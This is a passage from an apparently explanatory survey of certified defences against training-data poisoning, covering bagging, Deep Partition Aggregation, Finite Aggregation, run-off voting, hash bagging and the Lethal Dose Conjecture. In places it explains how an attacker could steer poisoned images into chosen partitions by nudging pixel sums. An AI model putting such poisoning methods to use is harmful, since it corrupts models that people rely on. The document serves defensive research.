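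Each of these certificates covers one test image. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. A later section describes their approach.

### Why the certificate can't be larger without further assumptions

Jia and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight. For any number of poisoned points above r*, some learning algorithm consistent with the estimated probabilities and some poisoned training set make the ensemble change its prediction or tie. The theorem assumes that the rounding terms are zero and that the probability bounds are compatible with one another; for example, the bounds for the top two labels can't add up to more than 1. Rose and Oprea add that the training examples, including the poisoned ones, must all be distinct, which they consider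 a mild condition.

The proof constructs a learning algorithm specifically for the attack. The algorithm gives the top label for every subsample the attacker is about to eliminate and the runner-up for every subsample that contains a poisoned point. The theorem therefore shows that the vote shares alone can't rule out a successful attack with r* + 1 points, so a larger certificate has to use something else the defender knows. It doesn't show that an attacker can break a real ensemble with that many points, because no one would use such an algorithm.

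Nearest-neighbour classification is a more familiar algorithm that comes close to the worst case. Suppose the base classifiers use it, and the attacker replaces randomly chosen training points with near-copies of the test image that carry the runner-up's label. Any model whose subsample includes one of these copies will predict that label. If the models trained on those subsamples would otherwise have voted 90 to 10, like the rest, the attacker would need 352 points to change the ensemble's prediction, compared with a certificate of 305. The gap is small because a single poisoned point is enough to determine a model's vote.

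Neural networks may be much harder to take over. Rose and Oprea call it pessimistic to assume that one poisoned point in the subsample compromises the learner, and whether a network trained on 100 digits would change its answer because of one odd image is an empirical question. Subsampling alone can't make use of a favourable answer. (For flipped labels, a later section describes certificates that do.)

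Rose and Oprea obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming a weaker attacker rather than by assuming more about the learner. The attacker can alter each image only slightly, and the defender adds random noise to the pixels of every subsample, which partly masks the alteration. With 10,000 base classifiers on MNIST and s = 100, this method certified robustness to substantially more poisoned points than plain bagging when the attacker could change an image by a distance of 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. At a distance of 2, equivalent to four such pixels, the advantage had almost disappeared. The noise also lowers accuracy, and plain bagging always did better when nothing was poisoned.

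## Deep Partition Aggregation: one model for each disjoint part of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020 and presented at ICLR in 2021, uses a fixed rule to put every training example into exactly one part. With bagging on random subsamples, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the attacker must not know the draws. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids both problems. The defender can publish the rule, and an attacker who knows it still can't change more votes than the certificate allows for.

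### From hashing to voting

The rule for assigning examples to parts is a hash function, which turns an example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the brightness values of all the pixels, divide the sum by the number of parts m, and use the remainder as the part number. With m = 1,200, an image whose pixel values add up to 30,007 goes into part 7, because 30,007 is 25 × 1,200 + 7.

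The defender then trains one neural network on each part only. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images into 1,200 parts leaves about 50 images for each network. All m networks vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. In a tie, the class with the smaller label wins, so a "1" beats a "7".

The number of models therefore determines the amount of data per model. A defender who uses bagging can train any number of models on 50 images each, but with disjoint parts, using 50 images per model requires exactly 1,200 models.

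### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Suppose an attacker makes r changes to the training set, each an insertion or a deletion. A single change affects only the part that the example belongs to, so at most r parts change. Training on any other part produces the same model and the same vote as before, so the attacker can change at most r votes.

At worst, every one of these votes moves from the winning class to the same rival. The winner loses r votes and the rival gains r, so the winner still wins if

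winner's votes − r ≥ rival's votes + r + t,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. Solving for r gives the certificate:

r* = ⌊(winner's votes − rival's votes − t) / 2⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The defender works this out for each rival class and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose that in an ensemble of 1,200 models, 900 vote that an image is a "7", 150 vote for "1", and the rest spread their votes over the other digits. The "1" would win a tie, so the certificate is ⌊(900 − 150 − 1)/2⌋ = 374. After 374 changes, the "7" still leads by at least 526 to 524. One more change could tie them at 525 votes each, which would make the prediction "1".

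No certificate can be larger than m/2, because even a unanimous vote of m models has a margin of m. With 50 models, the limit is 25 changes, or 24 if a tie would go to another class. A defender who wants larger guarantees has to split the data into more parts, which leaves each model with less to learn from.

Like the proof for bagging, the proof for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that inserting a single image can change a model's vote. It also assumes that deleting a single image can, which seems especially pessimistic, since a network trained on 49 images of digits instead of 50 will usually make the same prediction.

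### Why an alteration counts twice

Replacing one image with another can affect two parts, because the new image may have a different hash value. One part then loses an image and another gains one. Levine and Feizi therefore measure an attack by the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of them. Each replacement adds two to this number, so the 374 changes in the example cover 187 replacements.

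Jia and colleagues instead subtract the number of examples that the two training sets share from the size of the larger set. Altering one example in a set of n leaves n − 1 shared, so it counts as one change. The two measures give the same count when an attacker only inserts or only deletes examples.

To compare the certificates themselves, suppose that bagging uses subsamples of 50 images and that its votes split 75% to 12.5%, as above. The next table applies both methods' formulas to a training set of 60,000 images. Its last column includes the statistical correction from the previous section, with the same accepted error.

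| What the attacker does | Disjoint parts, 1,200 models | Bagging, exact probabilities | Bagging, estimated from 1,200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes points | 374 | 1,165 | about 800 |
| Inserts points | 374 | 585 | about 480 |
| Alters points | 187 | 447 | about 335 |

So bagging gives the larger certificate for the same vote shares. An attacker against disjoint parts knows where every point goes, and can put one poisoned point into each of 374 parts whose models vote for the winner. Under bagging, poisoned points land in subsamples at random, and several in the same subsample can change only one vote. An altered point also stays in the subsamples that held the original, so it doesn't affect a second set of them.

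Levine and Feizi argue that giving up randomness does little harm, and their example supports this for flipped labels. With 200 flips among 60,000 labels and 50 labels per model, the flips affect 15.4% of randomly drawn samples and at most 16.7% of disjoint parts. But an altered image can affect two parts, while a flipped label affects only one, so 200 altered images could affect 400 parts, or a third of them.

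In return, the defender gets a certificate that holds with certainty and requires no secrecy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, add that bagging's error bound covers only a test set of fixed size, so the total chance of a wrong certificate grows as a deployed system classifies more inputs.

Wang and colleagues also compare published results on CIFAR-10. Training on disjoint parts gives a certified accuracy of more than 46% at 10 poisoned points and about 34% at 20, while bagging gives less than 40% and less than 25%. However, these figures mix the two measures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bagging papers allow somewhat more general attacks. Ten alterations count as 20 changes for disjoint parts, so the fair comparison for ten alterations is about 34% against less than 40%, which doesn't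 show which method is better. The comparison for insertions is also slightly unfair to bagging, because the main curves of Jia and colleagues cover alterations as well.

### What has to stay separate

The proof holds only if an untouched part of the data always produces the same vote. Ordinary machine-learning code often breaks this condition, so the defender has to take care to meet it.

The part that an example goes into must depend only on the example itself. Suppose a defender sorted the images and assigned them to parts in rotation, the first to part 0, the second to part 1, and so on. An attacker could insert one image that sorts to the front of the list, which would move every other image to the next part and change all m models.

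Training also has to be deterministic. A neural network normally starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same 50 images can disagree. Levine and Feizi fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices, and sort the images within each part before training. The sorting also prevents an attacker from gaining anything by submitting the data in a different order. Bagging doesn't require deterministic training, because its label probabilities already average over the randomness of training.

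Levine and Feizi give each part its own fixed seed, which is the part's number. In all seven of their tests against general poisoning, this made the ensemble more accurate than a single shared seed did, by up to 0.92 percentage points. They suspect that a shared seed makes the models misclassify the same images, partly because it crops every part's training images in the same pattern.

Finally, the models can't share anything learned from untrusted data. Image classifiers usually rescale their input with constants such as the average brightness of the training set. The code that Levine and Feizi adapted computed these constants from the whole training set, even when training on a small subset, so a single inserted image would have changed the constants and therefore all m models. Even a tiny change can flip a close decision, and the proof doesn't account for this. Levine and Feizi therefore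 computed the constants separately for each part.

The same reasoning rules out tuning the learning rate on the untrusted data, or training one feature extractor on all of that data. As with bagging, a feature extractor trained on separate, clean data does no harm.

### Can an attacker exploit the hash function?

An attacker can easily manipulate the sum of the pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, and moving the image to any of 1,200 parts takes a total change of at most 600 levels, or less than one level per pixel. The attacker can therefore choose which model trains on each poisoned image without visibly changing the image.

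This does not weaken the certificate, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned point lands in a different part and that all of these parts belong to models that were voting for the winner. An attacker who steers points can at most bring about this worst case. Sending 300 images to a single part could change only one vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the objection as a confusion, which the simple pixel sum has encouraged among researchers.

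I think the objection has some merit for attacks larger than the certificate covers. As Wang and Feizi point out, changing a real model's vote may take more than one poisoned point. If it takes five, an attacker who can choose which parts the points land in needs 1,875 points to change 375 models and overturn the vote of 900 to 150. The same number of points scattered at random would put five or more into only about 26 of the 1,200 parts. A defender who relies on this extra, unproven robustness should therefore make it difficult for attackers to choose where their points land.

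Wang and Feizi suggest multiplying each pixel value by a random weight, adding up the results, and using the remainder after division by a large prime number p as the image's hash value. An attacker can't work out where an image will go without the weights, so the defender should presumably keep them secret. The chance that two different images get the same hash value is at most 1/p. With p just above 2^48 and two independent sets of weights, the chance that any two different images among 1.28 million training images match on both hash values is about 10^−17. Sorting the images by hash value is then faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

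### Results against insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German collection of 39,209 training photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They summarize each test by its median certified robustness, the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. Attack size is the number of insertions and deletions, and an alteration counts as one of each, so the figures have to be halved for alterations.

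| Data set | Parts (m) | Average images per part | Median certified robustness | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
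| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

On MNIST, voting makes up for very weak models. With 3,000 parts, a single network is wrong about half of the time, yet the ensemble is right on 93% of the test images, presumably because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. Moving from 1,200 to 3,000 parts raises the median certified robustness only from 448 to 509 and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The gain is small because the correct digit's lead shrinks. With 1,200 parts, it leads by at least 75% of the votes on half of the test images, but with 3,000 parts that figure drops to 34%.

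On CIFAR-10, cutting the data into more parts lowers both the ensemble's accuracy and its median guarantee. On half of the images, the lead is at least 36% of the votes with 50 parts, but only 4% with 250. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble is wrong on more than half of the images even without poisoning, so certified accuracy can't reach 50% at any attack size. Even with 50 parts, the best of the three settings, the ensemble loses a lot of accuracy, and the median guarantee covers only nine insertions, or four alterations, in a training set of 50,000.

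The traffic signs show how suddenly this can happen. With 50 parts, each network trains on an average of about 18 pictures of each sign, and the median is 20. With 100 parts, the average is about nine pictures, the median falls to 4, and clean accuracy drops by a third. Some of the difficulty comes from the lighting, since a network's nine pictures of a sign may include none taken at dusk. Levine and Feizi tried evening out the brightness of every picture before training. With 50 parts, this raised the median from 20 to 23 and clean accuracy to 91.84%, and they report a larger benefit with 100 parts. The proof still holds because the correction treats each picture separately.

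These results suggest a rough rule for choosing m. A defender can train a few models on small fractions of the data, which is cheap, and stop dividing once they become too inaccurate for a vote to rescue. (A later section returns to this question with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.)

Training 1,200 networks on MNIST took between six and seven hours on one graphics processor, at about 20 seconds per network, and different machines can train different networks at the same time. Prediction is the larger burden, because every prediction requires running all m models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* extends the scheme to language models, which requires a vote for every fragment of text produced. The resulting delay remains an open problem.

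### A stronger version for flipped labels

Sometimes an attacker can change only the labels. A hospital might take its own X-ray images but pay outside workers to label them. Each model can then safely learn from all the images, provided it uses only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi call this version semi-supervised, the usual term for learning from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones.

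They first train a single network on all of the images without any labels. For MNIST, the network learns to tell how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, it learns to recognize when two distorted images come from the same original. In both cases, the network learns useful visual features. All m models share these features, and each learns from its own labels how the features relate to the classes. Since the slow training happens only once, each model takes less than a minute to train in most of the tests.

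The rule for dividing the data also changes. Because the images are trustworthy, the defender can sort them and assign them to the parts in turn, without the risk that an attacker inserts an image that shifts the others. This produces parts of equal size, while hashing leaves some models with fewer examples than others. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, switching from hashing to this method raised the median from 606 flips to 645. It made almost no difference on the other two data sets.

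A flipped label changes one part and so at most one vote. The certificate has the same formula as before, but it now counts flips. (The general version also loses only one vote per flip if its hash function ignores labels, as the pixel sum does. In the example with 900 votes against 150, the prediction is safe against 374 flips, not just 187.)

| Data set | Parts (m) | Median certified flips | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one model |
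|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.62% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 97.09% | 96.35% |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each model has only 50 labels, about five per class. Shared features raise such a model's accuracy from 23% to 76%. As a result, the ensemble certifies half of the test images against 392 label flips and keeps a clean accuracy of 89%. An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which simulates random label noise, had reached a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, that method could not certify most test images against even 200 flips, and its clean accuracy was below 60%.

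With few parts, the models agree so often that only m/2 limits the number of flips that can be certified. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, the median is 124 flips, which is practically the maximum. The two medians of 25 look one too high, since with 50 models the formula gives at most 25 for the class that wins every tie and at most 24 for the others. Perhaps Levine and Feizi report the smallest attack size at which certified accuracy falls below one half, in which case the other medians are also one too high.

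#### How much depends on the images

Levine and Feizi showed the role of the trusted images with an extreme test on the digits 1 and 7. A standard clustering algorithm first sorted all of the images, without using labels, into two groups of similar shapes. Levine and Feizi then gave each of 13,007 models a single labelled image. Each model assigns a test image the same label as its one labelled example if both are in the same group, and the other label otherwise.

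This ensemble classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. The result comes almost entirely from the clustering, because the 13,007 labels are used only to decide which group contains the ones. About 12,456 of them vote for the right answer, so an attacker has to flip almost half of the labels to change the result.

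An attacker who can add images can move the boundary between the two groups, and all 13,007 models use that boundary. In the other tests, one inserted image changes the training data of the shared network, which may change the features and therefore every vote. So a certificate for 392 flipped labels does not cover a single inserted image, even one with a correct label. Going back to hashing the images would not help, because that protects only the division into parts and not the features.

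The tests don't address how likely one picture is to do real damage in this way. For a guarantee, though, the defender has to know where the images came from. Pictures from the organization's own cameras may qualify, but pictures collected from the web don't, however carefully someone has checked their labels. A defender with untrusted pictures could instead combine the general version of the method with features from a separate, clean collection, and the certificate would then cover insertions and deletions too.

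## Overlapping parts, second votes and guarantees for a whole test set

The certificates for bagging and for disjoint parts depend only on how many models vote for each class. To prove more from the same training data, a defender needs information beyond these vote counts. Finite Aggregation uses which models share data, and Run-Off Election uses each model's preference between the two leading classes. A collective certificate uses the fact that an attacker can poison the training set only once, however many inputs the ensemble later classifies. As with disjoint parts, altering an example counts as two changes.

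### Finite Aggregation

With disjoint parts, the certificate assumes that every change moves a vote from the winner to the rival. In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues train several models on each example and then check how many of those models vote for the winner.

The defender uses a hash function to split the training set into k × d disjoint pieces, rather than k larger ones, and a fixed rule to send each piece to d of the k × d models. Each model receives d pieces, so it still trains on 1/k of the data and should be about as accurate as a model trained on one of the k larger pieces. With k = 50 and d = 16, CIFAR-10 is split into 800 pieces of about 62 images, and each of the 800 models trains on about 1,000 images. Setting d = 1 gives Deep Partition Aggregation.

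A change now reaches d models, but there are d times as many models, so it reaches the same share of the votes as before. The benefit comes from disagreement among the models that share a piece. If the attacker takes over a model that votes for the winner, the winner's lead over a given rival can fall by two votes. The lead can fall by one vote if the model votes for a third class, and it can't fall at all if the model already votes for the rival. For each piece, the defender adds up these losses over the models that share it. The prediction is certified against r changes if the r most damaging pieces together can't overturn the lead over any rival.

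In the paper's toy example, six models train on disjoint parts. Three vote "cat", and "dog", "deer" and "bird" get one vote each. One inserted image can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which makes it 2 to 2, and "dog" wins if the tie rule favours it. With d = 2 there are 12 models, and the votes split in the same proportions, with six for "cat" and two for each of the others. Each piece goes to two neighbouring models, and in this example no two neighbours both vote "cat". One inserted image can therefore remove only one "cat" vote, although it can add two "dog" votes by also changing the neighbour's vote. "Cat" still wins 5 to 4.

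The result depends on which models vote "cat". If two neighbours did, one image could change both votes and make it 4 to 4. For a given set of models, the finer certificate is never smaller than the basic one, but it is larger only if models that share data disagree.

A short calculation limits how much overlap can add. Let g be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Averaged over all models, each model that the attacker takes over lowers the lead by 1 + g votes. Even if the disagreement is spread perfectly evenly over the pieces, the certificate therefore can't exceed

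k × g / (1 + g),

compared with about k × g / 2 for disjoint parts. For k = 50 and a lead of 36%, the two figures are 13 changes and 9. The improvement is always less than a factor of two, and it vanishes as the vote becomes unanimous.

The measured gains are smaller. With d = 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (k = 50) rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at ten changes. It rose from 77.12% to 80.17% at 300 changes on MNIST (k = 1,200), and from 30.19% to 34.96% at 15 changes on the traffic signs (k = 100). These were the largest gains on each data set, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

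The method requires training d times as many models and running all of them for every prediction. The MNIST result needed 38,400 networks. At 20 seconds per network, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments, training them would take about nine days on one graphics processor.

These comparisons also mix two effects, because the ensembles differ in size as well as in their certificates. Wang and colleagues separate these effects by applying both certificates to the same models. With the 1,600 CIFAR-10 models, the finer certificate was larger for 38% of the test images, by 1.18 changes on average. With the 38,400 MNIST models, it was larger for 58% of the images, by about 18 changes. A larger ensemble also has fewer ties, which explains an extra gain on the traffic signs at 24 changes, from 14.27% to 17.61%. When d was small, the results were sometimes slightly worse than with disjoint parts.

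If d grew without limit, each example would enter each model's training data independently with probability 1/k, which is a form of random subsampling. Finite Aggregation therefore falls between disjoint parts and bagging, but it needs no random draws or statistical estimates.

### A second vote between the two leading classes

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting. The two classes with the most votes in the first round advance, and every model then votes for whichever of them it scored higher. The second round uses scores that an ordinary majority vote ignores. For example, a model that votes "deer" in the first round may still give "cat" a much higher score than "dog".

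Suppose 50 models trained on disjoint parts cast 20 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog", 10 for "deer" and 6 for "frog", and "cat" wins all ties. The basic certificate covers three changes, since a fourth would put "dog" ahead 18 to 16. In a run-off, the 16 models that voted for "deer" or "frog" vote again between "cat" and "dog". If 12 of them vote for "cat", it wins 32 to 18.

An attacker can beat this system in two ways:

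- **Eliminate "cat" in the first round.** Two other classes have to overtake it. A vote that moves from "cat" to "deer" narrows the gap to "deer" by two and the gap to "dog" by one. The attacker can move five votes to "deer" and one to "dog", which leaves "cat" with 14 votes and the other two with 15 each. This takes six changes.
- **Beat "cat" in the second round.** For "dog", this takes eight changes, since seven only produce a tie at 25. The attacker can also try to get "deer" into the run-off instead, by moving votes from "dog" to "deer". This lowers the runner-up's vote, and "deer" then still has to beat "cat". If "cat" leads "deer" by at least 14 votes in a direct comparison, this also takes at least eight changes.

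The smallest successful attack therefore takes six changes, so the certificate covers five instead of three. The proof has to cover both rounds because the run-off margin alone would give seven.

For disjoint parts, Rezaei and colleagues use dynamic programming to compute how many changes to the training data an attacker needs to eliminate a class in the first round, working up from small vote gaps to larger ones. When a third class has to reach the run-off and then win it, they count only the step that needs more changes, because the same changes might serve for both. The method also works with overlapping parts, although the proof then uses a simpler bound. In a two-class problem, the second round repeats the first, so it adds nothing.

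The second vote requires no extra training. On disjoint parts, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on the traffic signs. Training the CIFAR-10 models for 250 disjoint parts took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. With 50 parts, disjoint parts and a second vote certified more images than Finite Aggregation with d = 32 against 15 or more changes to the training data.

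The second vote slightly lowers clean accuracy, because it relies on models that preferred neither of the two leading classes. For small attacks, this loss can outweigh the benefit. In one setting on the traffic signs, adding a second vote to Finite Aggregation lowered certified accuracy at five changes from 82.71% to 82.59%.

An anonymous reviewer suggested another way to spend the extra computing time. The defender keeps the disjoint parts, trains d networks on each part from different random seeds, and averages their scores before the part casts its single vote. An inserted example can still affect only one vote. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, where each network trains on one fiftieth of the data:

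| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint parts | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation, second vote | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| Averaged networks, second vote | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
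| Finite Aggregation, second vote | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Averaged networks, second vote | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The paper's headline gain of 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation comes from the last row. Little of that gain comes from the second vote, which added at most 3.70 points to averaged networks on CIFAR-10. The row is also odd because, at 20 changes, going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised certified accuracy from 27.47% to 47.61%, while the same step on the traffic signs never made a difference of even half a point. Averaging a few more networks is unlikely to have such a large effect, so training may also have differed in some other way. The rows with 800 networks are more reliable.

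### Hash bagging

An attacker who knows the draws in ordinary bagging can poison the most frequently drawn points. Once the poisoned points reach more than half of the models, the attacker controls every vote and no prediction can have a certificate. Chen and colleagues therefore limit how many models a point can reach. If the limit is c out of m models, the attacker needs more than m/(2c) points to reach half of them. (The paper prints n in place of m in this bound, but its own definition gives m.)

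Hash bagging starts with the subsample size s. A hash function divides the n training points into about n/s disjoint subsamples, each used to train one model. If the defender wants more models, a second hash function divides the whole set again, and so on. An inserted or deleted point affects at most one model per division. With six training points, three models and subsamples of three, the first hash function supplies two subsamples and the second supplies the third, so no point affects more than two models.

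Hash bagging does much better than ordinary bagging when the attacker knows the subsamples. One test used 35,211 records of a bank's telemarketing calls and 20 models, each trained on 5% of the records. Certified accuracy with ordinary bagging was 32.3% at one change and zero at two, compared with 77.9% and 74.0% with hash bagging. In ordinary bagging, about a dozen records would land in six or more of the 20 subsamples by chance, so two well-chosen records can affect more than half of the models.

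In this test, however, 20 subsamples of 5% use each record exactly once, so hash bagging is the same as training on disjoint parts. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures of clothing, Chen and colleagues fixed s at 1% of the data and varied m. Robustness rose until the subsamples covered the training set once, then fell slightly. Hash bagging lets the defender choose m and s separately, but overlap doesn't strengthen its certificate, which counts the damage less finely than Finite Aggregation's does.

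The tests also show how much the certified accuracy of ordinary bagging depends on keeping its draws secret. On Fashion-MNIST with 50 models, an attacker who knows the draws reduces certified accuracy to zero with five changes. Jia and colleagues' certificate, which assumes that the attacker doesn't know them, still gives 65.6% at five changes and 52.0% at ten. In this test, that certificate is weaker than Chen and colleagues' own certificate for ordinary bagging only for the smallest attack, although they rank it below theirs. Hash bagging reached 86.4% at five changes and 82.5% at ten without any secrecy.

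### One poisoned training set for all test inputs

Ordinary certified accuracy allows the attacker a different poisoned training set for each input. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three models, three images and an attacker who can take over one model. Each image has two correct votes and one wrong one, and a different model is wrong each time:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
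|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | wrong | correct | correct |
| Image 2 | correct | wrong | correct |
| Image 3 | correct | correct | wrong |

The attacker can change the result for any single image by taking over one of the two models that classify it correctly, so no image has a certificate of its own. But taking over model 1 doesn't change the result for image 1, because model 1 already gets that image wrong. Whichever model the attacker chooses, one of the three predictions stays correct, so the collective certificate is one out of three.

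To compute it for a real test set, the defender searches for the worst attack. For disjoint parts, let a₁, …, aₘ be 1 for every part the attacker changes and 0 for the rest, with

a₁ + … + aₘ ≤ r.

The search looks for the choice that changes the most predictions. A prediction counts as changed if some rival class wins once all the models from changed parts vote for it. The size of the test set minus the largest possible number of changed predictions is the number guaranteed to stay the same. A defender who knows the true labels can count only the correct predictions, which gives a guaranteed accuracy.

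This is a binary integer linear program, an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. Such problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly. With 50 parts and ten changes, there are about 10 billion possible attacks. For ordinary bagging, the variables are the n training points rather than the m models, which makes the search far larger.

Chen and colleagues use a standard solver with a limit of two seconds per test input, or about five and a half hours for 10,000 inputs. If time runs out, the solver's upper limit on the damage still gives a valid guarantee. They also leave out predictions that r changes could never overturn. They can also split the test set into groups and let the attacker choose a different attack for each group, which gives the ordinary certificates when each group contains one image. This gives the attacker more freedom than in reality, so the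 guarantee is valid but weaker than the exact answer. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

They solved the two-class problems exactly within 100 seconds. The ten-class problems were too hard for that, and splitting the test set usually gave better results than a time-limited search over all of it. The next table gives certified accuracy for 50 models on disjoint parts:

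| Data set | Changes | One image at a time | Whole test set, time limit | Groups of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.64% | 59.85% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.05% | 48.48% | 51.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 86.35% | 87.19% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 82.46% | 83.27% | 83.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of three to four percentage points is about what Finite Aggregation achieved by training 32 times as many models, but this method requires no extra training. However, its guarantee only limits the total number of errors, without identifying which predictions will withstand the attack. A company worried about its overall error rate can use it, but it gives no additional protection to a person whose loan application the attacker wants rejected. The guarantee also applies to a fixed collection of inputs, so a deployed system can compute it only for a batch or for inputs it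 has already received.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These gains are all modest, and Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a reason in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a given input, let q be the number of clean training examples that the best possible learner needs to classify it correctly with some fixed probability (q stood for a probability in the section on bagging). They conjecture that, with n training examples and an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/q changes. Beyond that, some attack would reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of random guessing.

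Intuitively, if n/q of the n training examples are poisoned, a random sample of q examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs q examples can't count on a clean sample. The lethal dose can differ between inputs because q can. For example, a handwritten "1" is easy to learn, so it should be harder to attack than an "8".

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three simplified problems. In the easiest, there are as many possible inputs as classes, and the learner only has to match labels to inputs. With 100 classes, it needs on the order of 100 clean examples, and an attacker needs to change on the order of 1% of the training set. In the hardest, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorize each one. With a million equally likely inputs, it needs on the order of a million examples, and the attacker has to change only about one in a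 million. Both proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels.

The third problem is closer to real data. The classes form bell-shaped clouds of points with equal spread, and the correct label is that of the nearest centre. An input's difficulty depends on the gap between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres. For small gaps, the paper proves that q is at least proportional to 1/gap, and that an attacker needs a share of the data at most proportional to the gap.

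Those two results give the n/q rule only if q is close to its lower limit, and for small gaps it isn't. The error of an estimated centre shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many clean examples to detect. But if the defence uses the median of each class, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs falls only by a factor of about ten. By this reasoning, for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes, a defence can tolerate more poison than the conjecture allows.

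If each disjoint part contains q examples, there are n/q parts, and a lead of a fixed share of the votes certifies a fixed fraction of n/q changes. On MNIST, parts of 50 images give n/q = 1,200, and Levine and Feizi's median guarantee was 448 changes. Where the conjecture holds, no other way of splitting the data or counting the votes could improve on disjoint parts by more than a constant factor. The factor-of-two limit on the benefit of overlap is consistent with this. A constant factor can still matter in practice, since doubling the CIFAR-10 median from 9 changes to 18 would be a considerable improvement.

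Larger gains would have to come from learners that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the base classifiers on images randomly distorted according to ready-made recipes. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data. The defender could then use twice as many parts, and the ensemble tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of changes tolerated more than tripled. The new models also trained with smaller batches and made three to five times as many passes over their data, so the distortions may not explain all of the improvement.

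By the same argument, a defence that clearly beats disjoint parts should contain a more efficient learner. Jia and colleagues had reported a nearest-neighbour defence for CIFAR-10 that tolerated far more poison than disjoint parts when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by a fixed description of their edges rather than by features learned from the data. When Wang and colleagues used the same description and a similar nearest-neighbour rule in the base classifiers of a disjoint-parts ensemble, the ensemble became about as robust as Jia and colleagues' defence.

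## Guarantees that use how many flipped labels each model can withstand

The certificates for disjoint and overlapping parts assume that a single poisoned point gives the attacker control of any model that trains on it. This is plausible for a model trained on 50 labels, but a single wrong label among 5,000 will rarely change a prediction. The assumption also makes small ensembles look useless, because a certificate for ten models can never cover more than five flips, however little each flip affects them.

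Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption. They replace it with the smallest number of changes to each model's training data that would change that model's vote.

Suppose three models sort emails into "legitimate" and "spam". All three vote "legitimate", which also wins ties, and changing their votes takes 5, 8 and 12 flipped labels respectively. Counting votes alone gives a certificate of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 flip. But the attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 5 + 8 = 13 flips, so the prediction is safe against 12.

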